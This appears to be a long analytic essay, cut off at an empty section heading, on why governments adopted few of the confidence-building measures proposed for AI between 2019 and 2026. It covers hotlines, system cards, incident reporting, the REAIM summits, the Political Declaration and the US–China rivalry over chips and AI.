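# Why governments did not adopt most of the confidence-building measures proposed for AI

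## What confidence-building measures are and which ones were proposed for AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step by which states reduce mistrust or the risk of accidental conflict, usually by communicating, notifying or showing something, without limiting what they may possess. Diplomats began using the term after 35 states agreed in Helsinki in 1975 to exchange information about their major military activities. Since 2019 researchers, and later AI companies, have proposed similar measures for AI, including hotlines between governments, shared accident reports and exchanges of test results. Governments adopted few of these before September 2026, when the United States and China agreed on a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. The reasons are disputed, and part of the dispute is about what the proposals contained and who would have had to act on them.

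*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites the usual United Nations definition of CBMs, which is looser than the one above. It defines them as "planned procedures" that prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. Almost any friendly gesture between governments could fit this definition, so it helps to look at how CBMs work.

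### How such a measure works

Advance notice of a military exercise is an example of a confidence-building measure. When a government moves tens of thousands of troops towards a border to train them, the movement looks much like the start of an invasion to the neighbour's intelligence officers, who may advise their own government to mobilise. If the first government has announced the dates, place and numbers beforehand and invited foreign officers to watch, the neighbour can compare the troops it sees with the notice. A government planning to attack could send a false notice, but it would give up part of its surprise, and the observers would soon spot the difference. The neighbour has some reason to believe the notice because sending one would disadvantage an attacker more than a government that is only training its troops.

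The Helsinki measures covered voluntary notice and observation of this kind. The Stockholm Document of 1986 included measures the parties could verify. The Vienna Document of 1990 covered both immediate risk reduction and routine dealings between armed forces, including on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information.

A hotline works differently. A call doesn't prove anyone's intentions, but it lets one side ask the other what happened instead of guessing. *AI and International Stability* (2021) is a catalog of measures by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It points out that private talks between militaries also allow more back-and-forth than public statements do, with less pressure to look strong.

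AI makes credible signals harder to send. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show another pilot the missiles under it, but software has no such outward sign. A navy could paint a mark on its autonomous drones, but it could just as easily leave the mark off. As CNAS concedes, other navies would therefore trust the mark only if everyone had strong reasons to be truthful and few to deceive. Rules about conduct work better because outsiders can watch how a drone behaves without reading its code. They can observe much less of a language model running on a company's servers.

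### Where the category ends

Under arms control, states agree not to research, produce, field or use certain weapons, or certain features of weapons, whereas a CBM leaves their arsenals alone. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Puscas divides CBMs into actions to take, such as sharing information, and actions to avoid. For the latter, she cites a 1999 version of the Vienna Document that capped the number of very large exercises (more than 40,000 troops, or 900 battle tanks) over three years. The cap restricted what armies did with their forces but not the size of those forces.

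Verification checks whether parties keep an agreement. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, members can collect data on some military activities from observation aircraft. A CBM can include some verification, as the Stockholm measures did, but it does not have to, because often there is no promise to verify. A state that publishes its procedures for testing military AI, for example, has not promised to give anything up.

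Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas's later study has the same title), distinguish CBMs from domestic regulation. Domestic regulation governs how companies treat consumers inside one country or region, while CBMs concern what states believe about one another. One document can serve both purposes. A safety report that a company publishes under a national law may protect customers and also reassure a foreign defence ministry. If the law requires the report to go only to the country's own regulator, the foreign defence ministry never sees it and cannot be reassured by it.

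Most CBMs are voluntary, and they have had modest success outside AI. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states use standard forms to report on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Puscas describes these reports as scant and inconsistent, and attributes this more to unwillingness than to a lack of staff. CNAS (2024), in a later study of autonomous and uncrewed systems, found promise in measures built on existing air and sea safety rules but acknowledged that successful CBMs "have been rare in practice". Some neglect should therefore be expected for any CBM, and an explanation of the AI case has to account for the neglect beyond that.

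### The early catalogs: Imbrie and Kania, Horowitz and Scharre

Imbrie and Kania published the first of the main catalogs, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They worried that militaries would rush to deploy unsafe or untested systems to gain an advantage. They wanted measures that would correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more visible, and guard against unintended escalation.

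CSET's early 2020 article *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* arranges its proposed steps roughly from easy to hard. American, Chinese and Russian experts would start by agreeing on common definitions. Unofficial dialogues ("Track 2") and dialogues that included some officials ("Track 1.5") would discuss concrete safety problems. Governments would support shared methods for testing AI systems and add AI to the agenda of existing talks about cyber security and nuclear stability. If those steps went well, governments could share safety techniques with rivals. The precedent was the permissive action link, a cryptographic lock against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which the United States developed and offered to share during the Cold War.

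Imbrie and Kania also stated the main objection to their own proposals. Cooperation on safety makes accidents less likely, but it may also make a rival's weapons more reliable and so lead the rival to deploy them sooner. They did not resolve this trade-off, and it has remained a concern since.

The CNAS catalog of January 2021 is longer and almost wholly military. Horowitz and Scharre offered its ideas for discussion without advocating any particular one. Some are general, such as talks between armed forces, unofficial expert dialogues and a code of conduct. Others address the unreliability of AI by having militaries publish how they test their systems, agree on testing standards, or keep autonomous systems out of disputed areas. For nuclear weapons, Horowitz and Scharre considered a pledge of strict human control over every launch decision and a ban on uncrewed launch platforms. By the catalog's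 own distinction, the ban looks more like arms control than confidence-building, though nuclear states would have had little to give up, since as far as the two knew, none had deployed such a platform.

Horowitz and Scharre's most developed idea is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between United States and Soviet warships. States would agree on rules of the road for drones and other autonomous craft, tell one another about deployments in disputed areas and consult when something went wrong, possibly over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre wanted self-enforcing rules, meaning that a state would hurt itself by breaking one, but they doubted that every useful rule would have this property. Submarine commanders in the First World War, for example, abandoned the old rules for stopping merchant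 ships because following them exposed submarines to attack.

### The six measures of the OpenAI–Berkeley workshop

By 2023, discussion of confidence-building measures for AI had widened from military systems to include foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and other organizations, published the proceedings in August 2023. They listed six measures and left out cyber risks, saying these deserved a separate forum.

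Governments of rival states would set up crisis hotlines for emergencies that involve AI, building on their existing military hotlines. After a clash, an official could ask who or what had caused it. In calmer times, the two sides could explain which acts they would not tolerate. Participants thought a hotline might work only if both sides agreed to some extent about the risks and believed that calling would reduce them.

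Incident sharing would involve both companies and governments. Laboratories that already know one another could meet to compare failures and near misses. For wider sharing, participants considered a database of security incidents, or an international body modeled on the computer emergency response teams that handle cyber attacks. They could not decide what would count as an incident. The term could cover events as different as the discovery that a model can design a biochemical agent and the use of a model in a disinformation campaign. It was also unclear why anyone would report honestly, or how to protect trade secrets and users' privacy if they did.

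Developers write model, transparency and system cards. A system card is a published document that describes a model's purpose, where it fails and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. It informs outsiders without giving them the model. Workshop participants wanted cards for defence uses to cover the risk of operators trusting the model too much. However, outsiders can rarely check a card, and a military adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do.

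Content provenance and watermarks help people recognise material that an AI system produced. Companies would build them in, for example by attaching a cryptographically secured record of a picture's origin and edits, or by hiding a statistical pattern in the output. Governments would commit, alone if need be, to use these tools in their diplomatic and security work. Workshop participants had in mind cases like the fake video of March 2022 in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. But watermarks are easy to damage. Paraphrasing can strip one from a text, and ordinary image compression can remove some from pictures. Shoker and colleagues add the political difficulty that states often like a technology because nobody can trace its misuse to them.

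The fifth measure pairs joint red teaming with table-top exercises. In red teaming, testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Companies would supply models and staff, and governments or international bodies could host the exercises. In 2022, NATO's cyber defence centre ran a comparable exercise for computer networks with more than two thousand experts from 32 countries. In a table-top exercise, officials and experts talk through an imaginary accident and learn how the other side would respond. Rivals could start with unofficial participants, although according to the proceedings even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low.

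Dataset and evaluation sharing is mainly a task for companies. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Laboratories would exchange datasets of requests that a model should refuse, including requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and would test their safeguards on common benchmarks. Smaller laboratories that cannot afford teams of outside specialists would gain most. American export rules restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information with foreigners, so many laboratories tested their models only on information outside those controls.

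### UNIDIR's list and who each proposal was for

Puscas returned to governments, with ten suggestions for states covering both military and civilian AI where it bears on international security. They include national AI strategies, talks between armed forces, legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, the publication of good testing practice and a UN expert group on CBMs for AI. The ten do not include hotlines or system cards, and she mentions incident reporting only as an example. All four catalogs share only some form of expert dialogue and some form of openness about testing, which is less than their common label suggests.

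In late May 2024 UNIDIR asked delegates from a range of states to score the suggestions from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for both political acceptability and likely impact. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, averaging 3.7, and voluntary publication of testing practices averaged 3.5. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. The expert group scored lowest, with 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact. Puscas concludes that states had the intent but differed over how far to commit themselves. The scores fit that reading but are weak evidence of what governments would do, because the delegates came from a selected group of states and rating a measure as acceptable in a closed workshop did not commit their governments to anything.

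Imbrie and Kania, Horowitz and Scharre, and Puscas all wrote mainly for governments, whereas Shoker and colleagues, reporting on the workshop, state that the measures could be carried out "either by AI labs or by relevant government actors". This is sensible advice, since companies build most of the models, but it makes it harder to say who neglected a measure. Of the six measures, only the hotline is entirely outside a company's power, so governments are responsible if none exists. When a developer publishes no system card, the developer is primarily responsible, and a government has ignored the idea only in the sense that it neither required cards nor published any for its own systems. Similarly, a company that shares its tests with another company has done something useful, but this does not mean that a state has adopted a CBM.

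The workshop's participants expected trouble. Diplomats might not know what the models inside their own borders could do, nobody had settled who would run the measures, and access to shared data would hardly tempt the United States or China, which have plenty. Six explanations now compete to account for what followed, and more than one of them may be true:

1. The United States and China came to treat AI as a contest for national security, and American export controls on advanced chips left little room for mutual reassurance.
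2. China distrusts military transparency, which it regards as an advantage for the stronger side.
3. Test results are too sensitive to share, and governments had limited power to obtain them from the companies that held them.
4. The United States changed its AI policy in 2025 and turned away from the kind of cooperation that the proposals presupposed.
5. No crisis had yet frightened leaders into accepting measures of this kind, as crises did in the Cold War.
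6. The proposals were themselves too vague, too poorly suited to AI or simply too new for governments to have acted on them.

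## What governments did with the proposals, 2023–2026

The six explanations can only be compared once it is clear what they have to explain. A government can praise a hotline in a speech, sign a declaration that mentions one, install the line, or use it to tell a rival something the rival did not know. People who say that governments ignored the proposals and people who say that governments took them up may simply have different points in this range in mind. A scale with four steps separates them:

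1. *Endorsed in words.* A government says that it favours the measure.
2. *Written into an agreed text.* Two or more governments accept a commitment that contains the measure, or one government puts it into law.
3. *Operating.* The commitment is in force and someone is carrying it out, for instance by filing reports, attaching labels or running tests.
4. *Operating with information that a rival can use.* The rival receives the information, it bears on something the rival fears, and the rival has some reason to believe it.

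Adoption begins at step 3, because a statement of intent alone is not adoption, but only step 4 achieves the purpose of a confidence-building measure. Measures do not always go through the steps in order. For example, foreign officials may read a system card that a company has published even though no government has agreed to anything.

### The six measures on the scale

Most government actions that resemble the workshop's measures are civilian rules about what companies must report, publish or label. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI products and the general-purpose models behind them. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover online services that generate or carry AI-made content.

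| Measure | Closest government action | Date | Step reached | What a rival government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | US–China incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | 2 when agreed | A line for warnings, if both sides use it |
| Incident sharing | Duties to report serious incidents under the AI Act and SB 53 | August 2025; January 2026 | 3, domestic or regional | Very little, since the reports go to regulators |
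| Model, transparency and system cards | Duty under SB 53 to publish a report on each new frontier model | January 2026 | 3, and part of the way to 4 | A public document that it cannot easily check |
| Content provenance and watermarks | China's labelling rules; marking duties in the AI Act | September 2025; 2024 | 3 in China, 2 or 3 in the EU | Almost nothing about how a state uses AI itself |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Public red-teaming event backed by the White House | August 2023 | 3, domestic | General findings about commercial models |
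| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Joint tests by allied governments' AI institutes | From 2024 | 3, allies only | Whatever the institutes choose to publish |

The scores can only reflect what governments have made public. If two intelligence services exchanged test results in secret, nobody outside would know.

For most of the period, governments set up no hotlines for AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI safety, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes the outcome as limited. In statements afterwards, the Americans complained of China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressures". The agencies that Camp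 and Bachman name on the two sides dealt with foreign affairs, commerce, technology and internet regulation. The paper names no defence ministry, though one would probably have to answer a call about a stray drone.

Governments went further on incident reporting. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The workshop had left open what counts as an incident, so legislators wrote definitions for their own purposes. California's includes, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. California's law keeps individual reports confidential and provides for anonymised yearly summaries from 2027, so foreign governments would see only the summaries.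 The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has also run a public monitor of AI incidents since 2023, but it draws on news reports that rival governments can already read.

System cards come closest to step 4 because anyone can read them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, including a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary 2025 guide to complying with the AI Act, send the detailed report to the AI Office instead. A third version grew out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China, began in May 2023 to set standards for generative AI. Companies voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD has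 published their answers since 2025.

China and the EU wrote labelling duties into their rules without an agreement between them. The workshop's request to governments was about their own diplomatic and security work, which the EU's AI Act does not cover because it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's marking duty would therefore not apply to an intelligence service that fabricated a video of a foreign president.

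Joint exercises took place, but not between rival governments. In 2023, with the White House as a partner, several American companies let visitors to DEF CON, a yearly hackers' convention in Las Vegas, try to make their models misbehave. Americans and Chinese met mainly in unofficial settings. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight such dialogues on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024, two of them specifically about the safety of frontier models. One long-running series, hosted by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, has produced a glossary of AI terms. With it, experts from both countries have made a start on the common definitions that CSET wanted as the first step of its programme, but neither government has to use the glossary.

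In March 2024, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious way to share evaluations in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*. States that had endorsed a new declaration on military AI would exchange their red teams' findings and their models' evaluation scores. They argued that test results show what a model does without revealing much about how it was built, which should make governments less nervous about sharing them. The proposal left out China, which had not endorsed the declaration. Governments began testing models together in 2024, but only with allies.

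### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the nearest thing to a general confidence-building agreement for military AI. The United States launched it in February 2023 and gathered signatures in the autumn. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that 45 countries joined in mid-November, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not China. A week later, Vergun (2023) reported 47 endorsers in a Pentagon news article, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. Camp and Bachman give 55 in April 2025, so most of the endorsers had joined by late November 2023.

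The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, is mainly about how each state should run its own armed forces. Under it, states should review the legality of their systems, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and train operators not to trust machines too much. They should also test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Documentation should be transparent to the state's own "relevant defense personnel".

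Only a few provisions of the November text concern what endorsing states tell others. These states will make their commitment public, "release appropriate information regarding their implementation" and continue discussions with one another. Each state decides for itself what information is appropriate, and the promise is a much weaker version of the openness about testing that the catalogs had proposed. The text does not set up a hotline, require states to notify anyone of an accident, or mention nuclear weapons.

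The Declaration gave like-minded states a place to talk for about a year, but it never gave the United States and China one. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 participants from 60 countries met in Washington in March 2024 and planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The work stopped when the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* still described the American effort as suspended.

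### The REAIM summits and the Biden–Xi statement

The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also brought in companies and researchers. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, compares the three outcome documents, all of which are non-binding. The table adds the Declaration and the one joint statement on military AI by the American and Chinese leaders.

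| Text | Date | States | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | Launched February 2023, wider endorsement November 2023 | 45 in mid-November 2023, 55 by April 2025 | Yes, as leader | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
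| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 40 three weeks later | No | No |

The Seoul Blueprint lists 20 actions on military AI's effects on peace and security, its responsible use and its future governance, but Just Security found it "light on how to operationalize" them. The organisers of the A Coruña summit tried to correct this, and their programme named confidence-building measures as one way of putting principles into practice. The resulting document covers human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the document also encourages states to exchange details of national oversight "where consistent with national security", a condition a state could satisfy without sharing anything.

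RSIS also compared the A Coruña text with the recommendations of a commission that the Dutch government set up to advise the summits. The text omits three of the commission's five core recommendations: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a network of experts and a permanent mechanism for dialogue. The nuclear omission is easy to understand, since no nuclear-armed state wants conditions on its arsenal. The omission of dialogue is more significant, because some form of expert dialogue was one of the two things on which the main catalogs agreed. RSIS attributes it to the cost of maintaining new forums.

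The early signatories also included few pairs of states that might fight each other, although a CBM is most useful between such states. ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto para que la IA en* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report, names the first 35 states to sign. The list includes Pakistan but not India, Armenia but not Azerbaijan, and Ukraine but not Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Greece and Turkey both signed, but both belong to NATO.

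Support fell as the texts became more specific. Both the United States and China endorsed the Hague document, only the United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, and neither endorsed the A Coruña text. Pandey quotes Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised the process, as saying that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Other reasons are possible. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that strained relations between the United States and Europe made some delegations wary of signing, and RSIS thinks the summit lost momentum when it was postponed from 2025. Three summits are too few to separate these causes, and more states could still endorse the latest text.

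The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted. This describes arms control well but explains less about confidence-building measures, unless governments expect that telling others about their systems would put them at a similar disadvantage.

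The United States and China reached one agreement about military AI. At their last meeting, in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment alongside France and Britain in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The agreement resembles the pledge of strict human control over nuclear launches that Horowitz and Scharre had considered.

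This success was surprising because China had refused two months earlier to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, mainly over its language about human involvement in nuclear decisions. The subject itself cannot have been the only obstacle. China may have preferred a statement between two leaders to a text that more than sixty states endorsed, or it may have objected to the particular wording.

The nuclear statement belongs at step 2. It contains no procedure that others could observe, and a Chinese command post with a human in charge looks the same from outside as one without. If neither government had meant to give the decision to a machine, agreeing required little of them and revealed little. Each gained an explicit commitment from the other that it could cite later. Camp and Bachman call the agreement a "significant breakthrough", which is fair as a comment on the diplomacy of the time, but it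 was a weak CBM.

### Ignored or diluted

One reading of this record is that governments ignored the proposals. Before September 2026 almost nothing in the record passed information about AI between rivals or bound them to do so. The Geneva talks ended in mutual complaint. The Declaration left out China and then stalled. At United Nations exchanges on military AI in June 2026, several states suggested that a possible future working group concentrate on topics such as confidence-building measures, as Just Security reports. Seven years after the first main catalog, CBMs were still a candidate for an agenda. (The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons concern arms control, and even these ended in November 2026 with two more years of discussion and no binding commitment, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.)

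Governments may have passed over the proposals more because they had other priorities than because they were hostile to them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before a 2026 dialogue on AI governance. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure. Most other groups ranked safety first.

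A rival interpretation is that governments adopted the proposals in diluted form, as weaker, narrower or purely domestic versions. The table of six measures contains several of these. The proposals themselves support this interpretation, since the workshop valued CBMs partly because they can start small and grow into formal rules. The Helsinki measures did not gain verification until 1986, so 1978 would have been too early to judge them. In March 2024, shortly before the Declaration's first plenary, Shoker and colleagues saw a "notable consensus" on military AI.

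The comparison with Helsinki has since become harder to sustain. The measures of the 1970s gained content over time and kept the Soviet Union involved, while the REAIM texts gained some content but lost the support of both leading AI powers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* asks whether middle powers will now advance rules and confidence-building measures. They can keep the forum alive, as RSIS also expects, but a confidence-building measure between the Netherlands and South Korea would not make the United States and China less suspicious of each other.

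The word "diluted" is also a problem. If every domestic rule that requires some openness about AI counts as a diluted CBM, then any government that regulates AI at all has adopted one, and the claim could hardly be false. The claim has substance only if a domestic rule can have some of the effects of a CBM without anyone having intended it.

### Can a domestic law reassure a foreign government?

Suppose a Chinese defence analyst reads the system card of a new American model, which the developer published because Californian law required it. The card is in one way more useful to her because it was not written for her. She might dismiss a document addressed to Beijing as propaganda, but a developer that makes false statements in this card risks a civil penalty under SB 53, which a voluntary card does not carry. The maximum of a million dollars per violation is a small sum for a frontier developer,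 but a lawsuit and the publicity would hurt more.

The card might also matter after an accident. Suppose it included a warning that the model often mistakes fishing boats for warships in aerial photographs, and an American military system built on that model later fired near a fishing boat. American officials would say that the system had malfunctioned. Shoker and colleagues argue that such a statement is more credible if someone disclosed the weakness beforehand. The analyst could look up the warning and see that it predated the accident.

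These benefits depend on the card describing the system that failed, which it often would not. The analyst worries about what the American armed forces do with AI, while the card describes a commercial product. The same base model can serve very different purposes after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), and a military version might have faults that the commercial one lacks. SB 53 also lets developers remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, and those are likely the passages she would most want to read. An entirely honest card could even alarm her, for instance by showing that the model is good at breaking into computer networks without describing how anyone intended to use that capability.

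A domestic law also does not reassure a rival government in a crisis the way a CBM can. Shoker and colleagues give the example of Russia, which continued to share information about missile launches with the United States under a Cold War arrangement after it invaded Ukraine. American officials could take some comfort from this because Russia could have stopped. By contrast, if California repealed SB 53, the reasons would probably be local, and if it kept the law during a crisis over Taiwan, a Chinese official would learn nothing about the federal government's policy.

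So such a law can incidentally give a rival some useful information, but little assurance. It moves system cards partway to step 4.

### Whether the proposals caused anything

For these four measures, the workshop was partly describing things that companies and officials had already begun, so the resemblance does not show that governments acted because of the proposals. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, five months before the workshop's proceedings appeared. Public databases of AI incidents already existed by that April. The White House announced the DEF CON exercise in May, and Shoker and colleagues describe its match with their participants' advice as coincidental. Their proceedings also mention that AI companies had just made commitments to the White House on provenance and watermarks.

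The Declaration also came before the proceedings, which recommend adding their measures to it. Biden signed his executive order on AI eight months after the Declaration's launch, so the order could explain at most the later campaign for endorsements, although Camp and Bachman present the Declaration as an outcome of it. The earlier catalogs are more likely to have influenced the Declaration. Horowitz, an author of the CNAS catalog, went to work on emerging technology at the Pentagon in 2022 and could have brought the catalog's ideas into American policy. This makes influence plausible but doesn't show which provisions, if any, came from the catalog. A small group of people moved between think tanks, companies and government in these years, and similar ideas would have circulated among them even without the catalog.

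The workshop proceedings noted that some of the suggested measures were "already being developed as consumer protections", and that much of the remaining work would be to persuade people of their value for international security. Governments went on to develop the consumer protections, but the persuasion largely failed.

Whether governments ignored or diluted a proposal depended on the measure. They ignored crisis hotlines until September 2026, and could hardly have diluted them, since a hotline between rivals cannot be purely domestic. System cards are the clearest example of dilution, because the domestic version is public and a rival can learn something from it. Governments adopted incident reporting but ignored incident sharing. They placed provenance duties on companies but ignored the request to bind their own ministries. Joint red teaming and evaluation sharing took place within countries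 and among allies, but governments ignored proposals to do either with rivals. The military texts are diluted throughout, and let each state disclose whatever information about testing it thinks appropriate.

Governments moved furthest where they had a domestic reason to act, such as protecting consumers or supervising companies. Before September 2026, a measure's usefulness to a foreign rival seems to have done very little to persuade governments to act on it, and this is what the six explanations have to account for.

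## The rivalry explanation: AI as a security contest, and chip controls

Governments may have neglected some confidence-building measures because the measures would have helped a rival. On this explanation, leaders in Washington and Beijing came to believe that the country ahead in AI would be more powerful overall, and they judged any exchange by what the other side would gain. American export controls on advanced chips then gave them a specific dispute about AI, which dominated the only official meeting on AI risk that the two governments held before 2026. The belief and the dispute reinforced each other, but they are separate causes and would have blocked different measures.

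### How AI became a matter of national survival

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival, which justifies secrecy and exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the "Copenhagen School" developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why governments treat some problems as emergencies and leave others, which may kill as many people, to ordinary policy. Someone with authority declares a threat, and if an audience whose support matters accepts the declaration, the government can do things that the audience would otherwise have resisted.

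In Washington, presidents and their officials declared AI a security matter, mainly to Congress, industry and allied governments. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that American officials treated AI first as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition and finally as a national security priority. Xiao works at a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is hardly a neutral observer, but events broadly fit her account. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. In February 2025 Vice President Vance warned an AI summit in Paris about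 "hostile foreign adversaries". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the speech and finds the same framing in what the major AI companies wrote to the government that year. It argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

The companies had their own reasons to accept the declaration, and they used it for different ends. Amazon, for example, told the government that open markets served national security best. Security arguments can evidently support selling abroad as well as secrecy, so one can predict little from them without knowing what a government does with them.

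China's leaders addressed a more domestic audience. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 described the technology as a new focus of international competition. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traces this to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the leadership's concern for the security of its own rule. According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, the success of ChatGPT heightened Chinese leaders' fears that they were losing ground to the United States and that the technology would spread ideas hostile to the regime, and they responded with rules on generative AI to preserve stability at home. A hotline to Washington would not have stopped chatbots from spreading such ideas in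 China.

Zeng describes the result as a security dilemma, in which each side sees the other's technical advances as threats. Confidence-building measures are meant to ease such dilemmas, so it is more puzzling that governments did not adopt most of those proposed for AI.

### Why an exchange became costly

If an American official proposed that the US and China swap results from tests for dangerous abilities in their newest models, colleagues who believed that AI decides national power would first ask what China would learn, rather than whether the swap might prevent an accident. Test results can show how far ahead the American model is and where its safeguards fail. A safety researcher would treat that information as a warning, but these colleagues would see it as an asset and want something valuable in return.

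Supporters of dialogue reason in the same way. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that talks would show Washington China's "successes and failures" in AI. Without talks, she said, Americans would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument is well suited to persuading American hawks, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it a strong reason to share nothing.

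Rivalry also makes restraint look like a loss. Xiao writes that governments first weigh any cooperative initiative by asking, "Does it advantage the other side?" In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), an NPR interview, the former State Department official Seth Center considered how Beijing might view American AI executives' calls for a slowdown. He thought Chinese leaders might take the calls as a warning for their own companies, or might see a chance to push Chinese models around the world while the Americans hesitated. A CBM by definition does not limit what a state may possess, so the fear of helping a rival should matter less here than in arms control, but it still matters if officials suspect that exchanging information is the first step towards limits.

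An official who proposes an exchange therefore takes a political risk. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they believed in a "winner-takes-all race" that the United States had to win by going faster. This belief rests on the theory that the first developer of AGI could use it to build a better system, which would build a better one still, until nobody else could catch up. Someone who accepts the theory will worry about even a small disclosure. A month earlier Dmitri Alperovitch, the chair of another think tank, had told a House committee that giving China cutting-edge chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress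 Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Few officials would have wanted to propose sharing safety tests after such testimony.

Karman Lucero writes in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* that few people in China now dare to contradict national policy, and that technology executives have had little say since the government cracked down on their industry in 2021 and 2022. A Chinese scientist who worried about losing control of AI could publish on the risk, but would have had trouble persuading a diplomat who had other instructions.

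Mehta was describing the general mood, however, which did not by itself rule out any measure. In the same week, White House officials were exploring a channel to Beijing for AI emergencies. The risks also vary greatly between measures. An exchange of evaluations could reveal much about a model, whereas a government on a hotline decides during each call what to reveal. Fear of losing a race is therefore a fairly good explanation for the lack of an evaluation exchange, but a poor one for the lack of a hotline. The chip controls are a better candidate for explaining the latter.

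### Chip controls as a grievance

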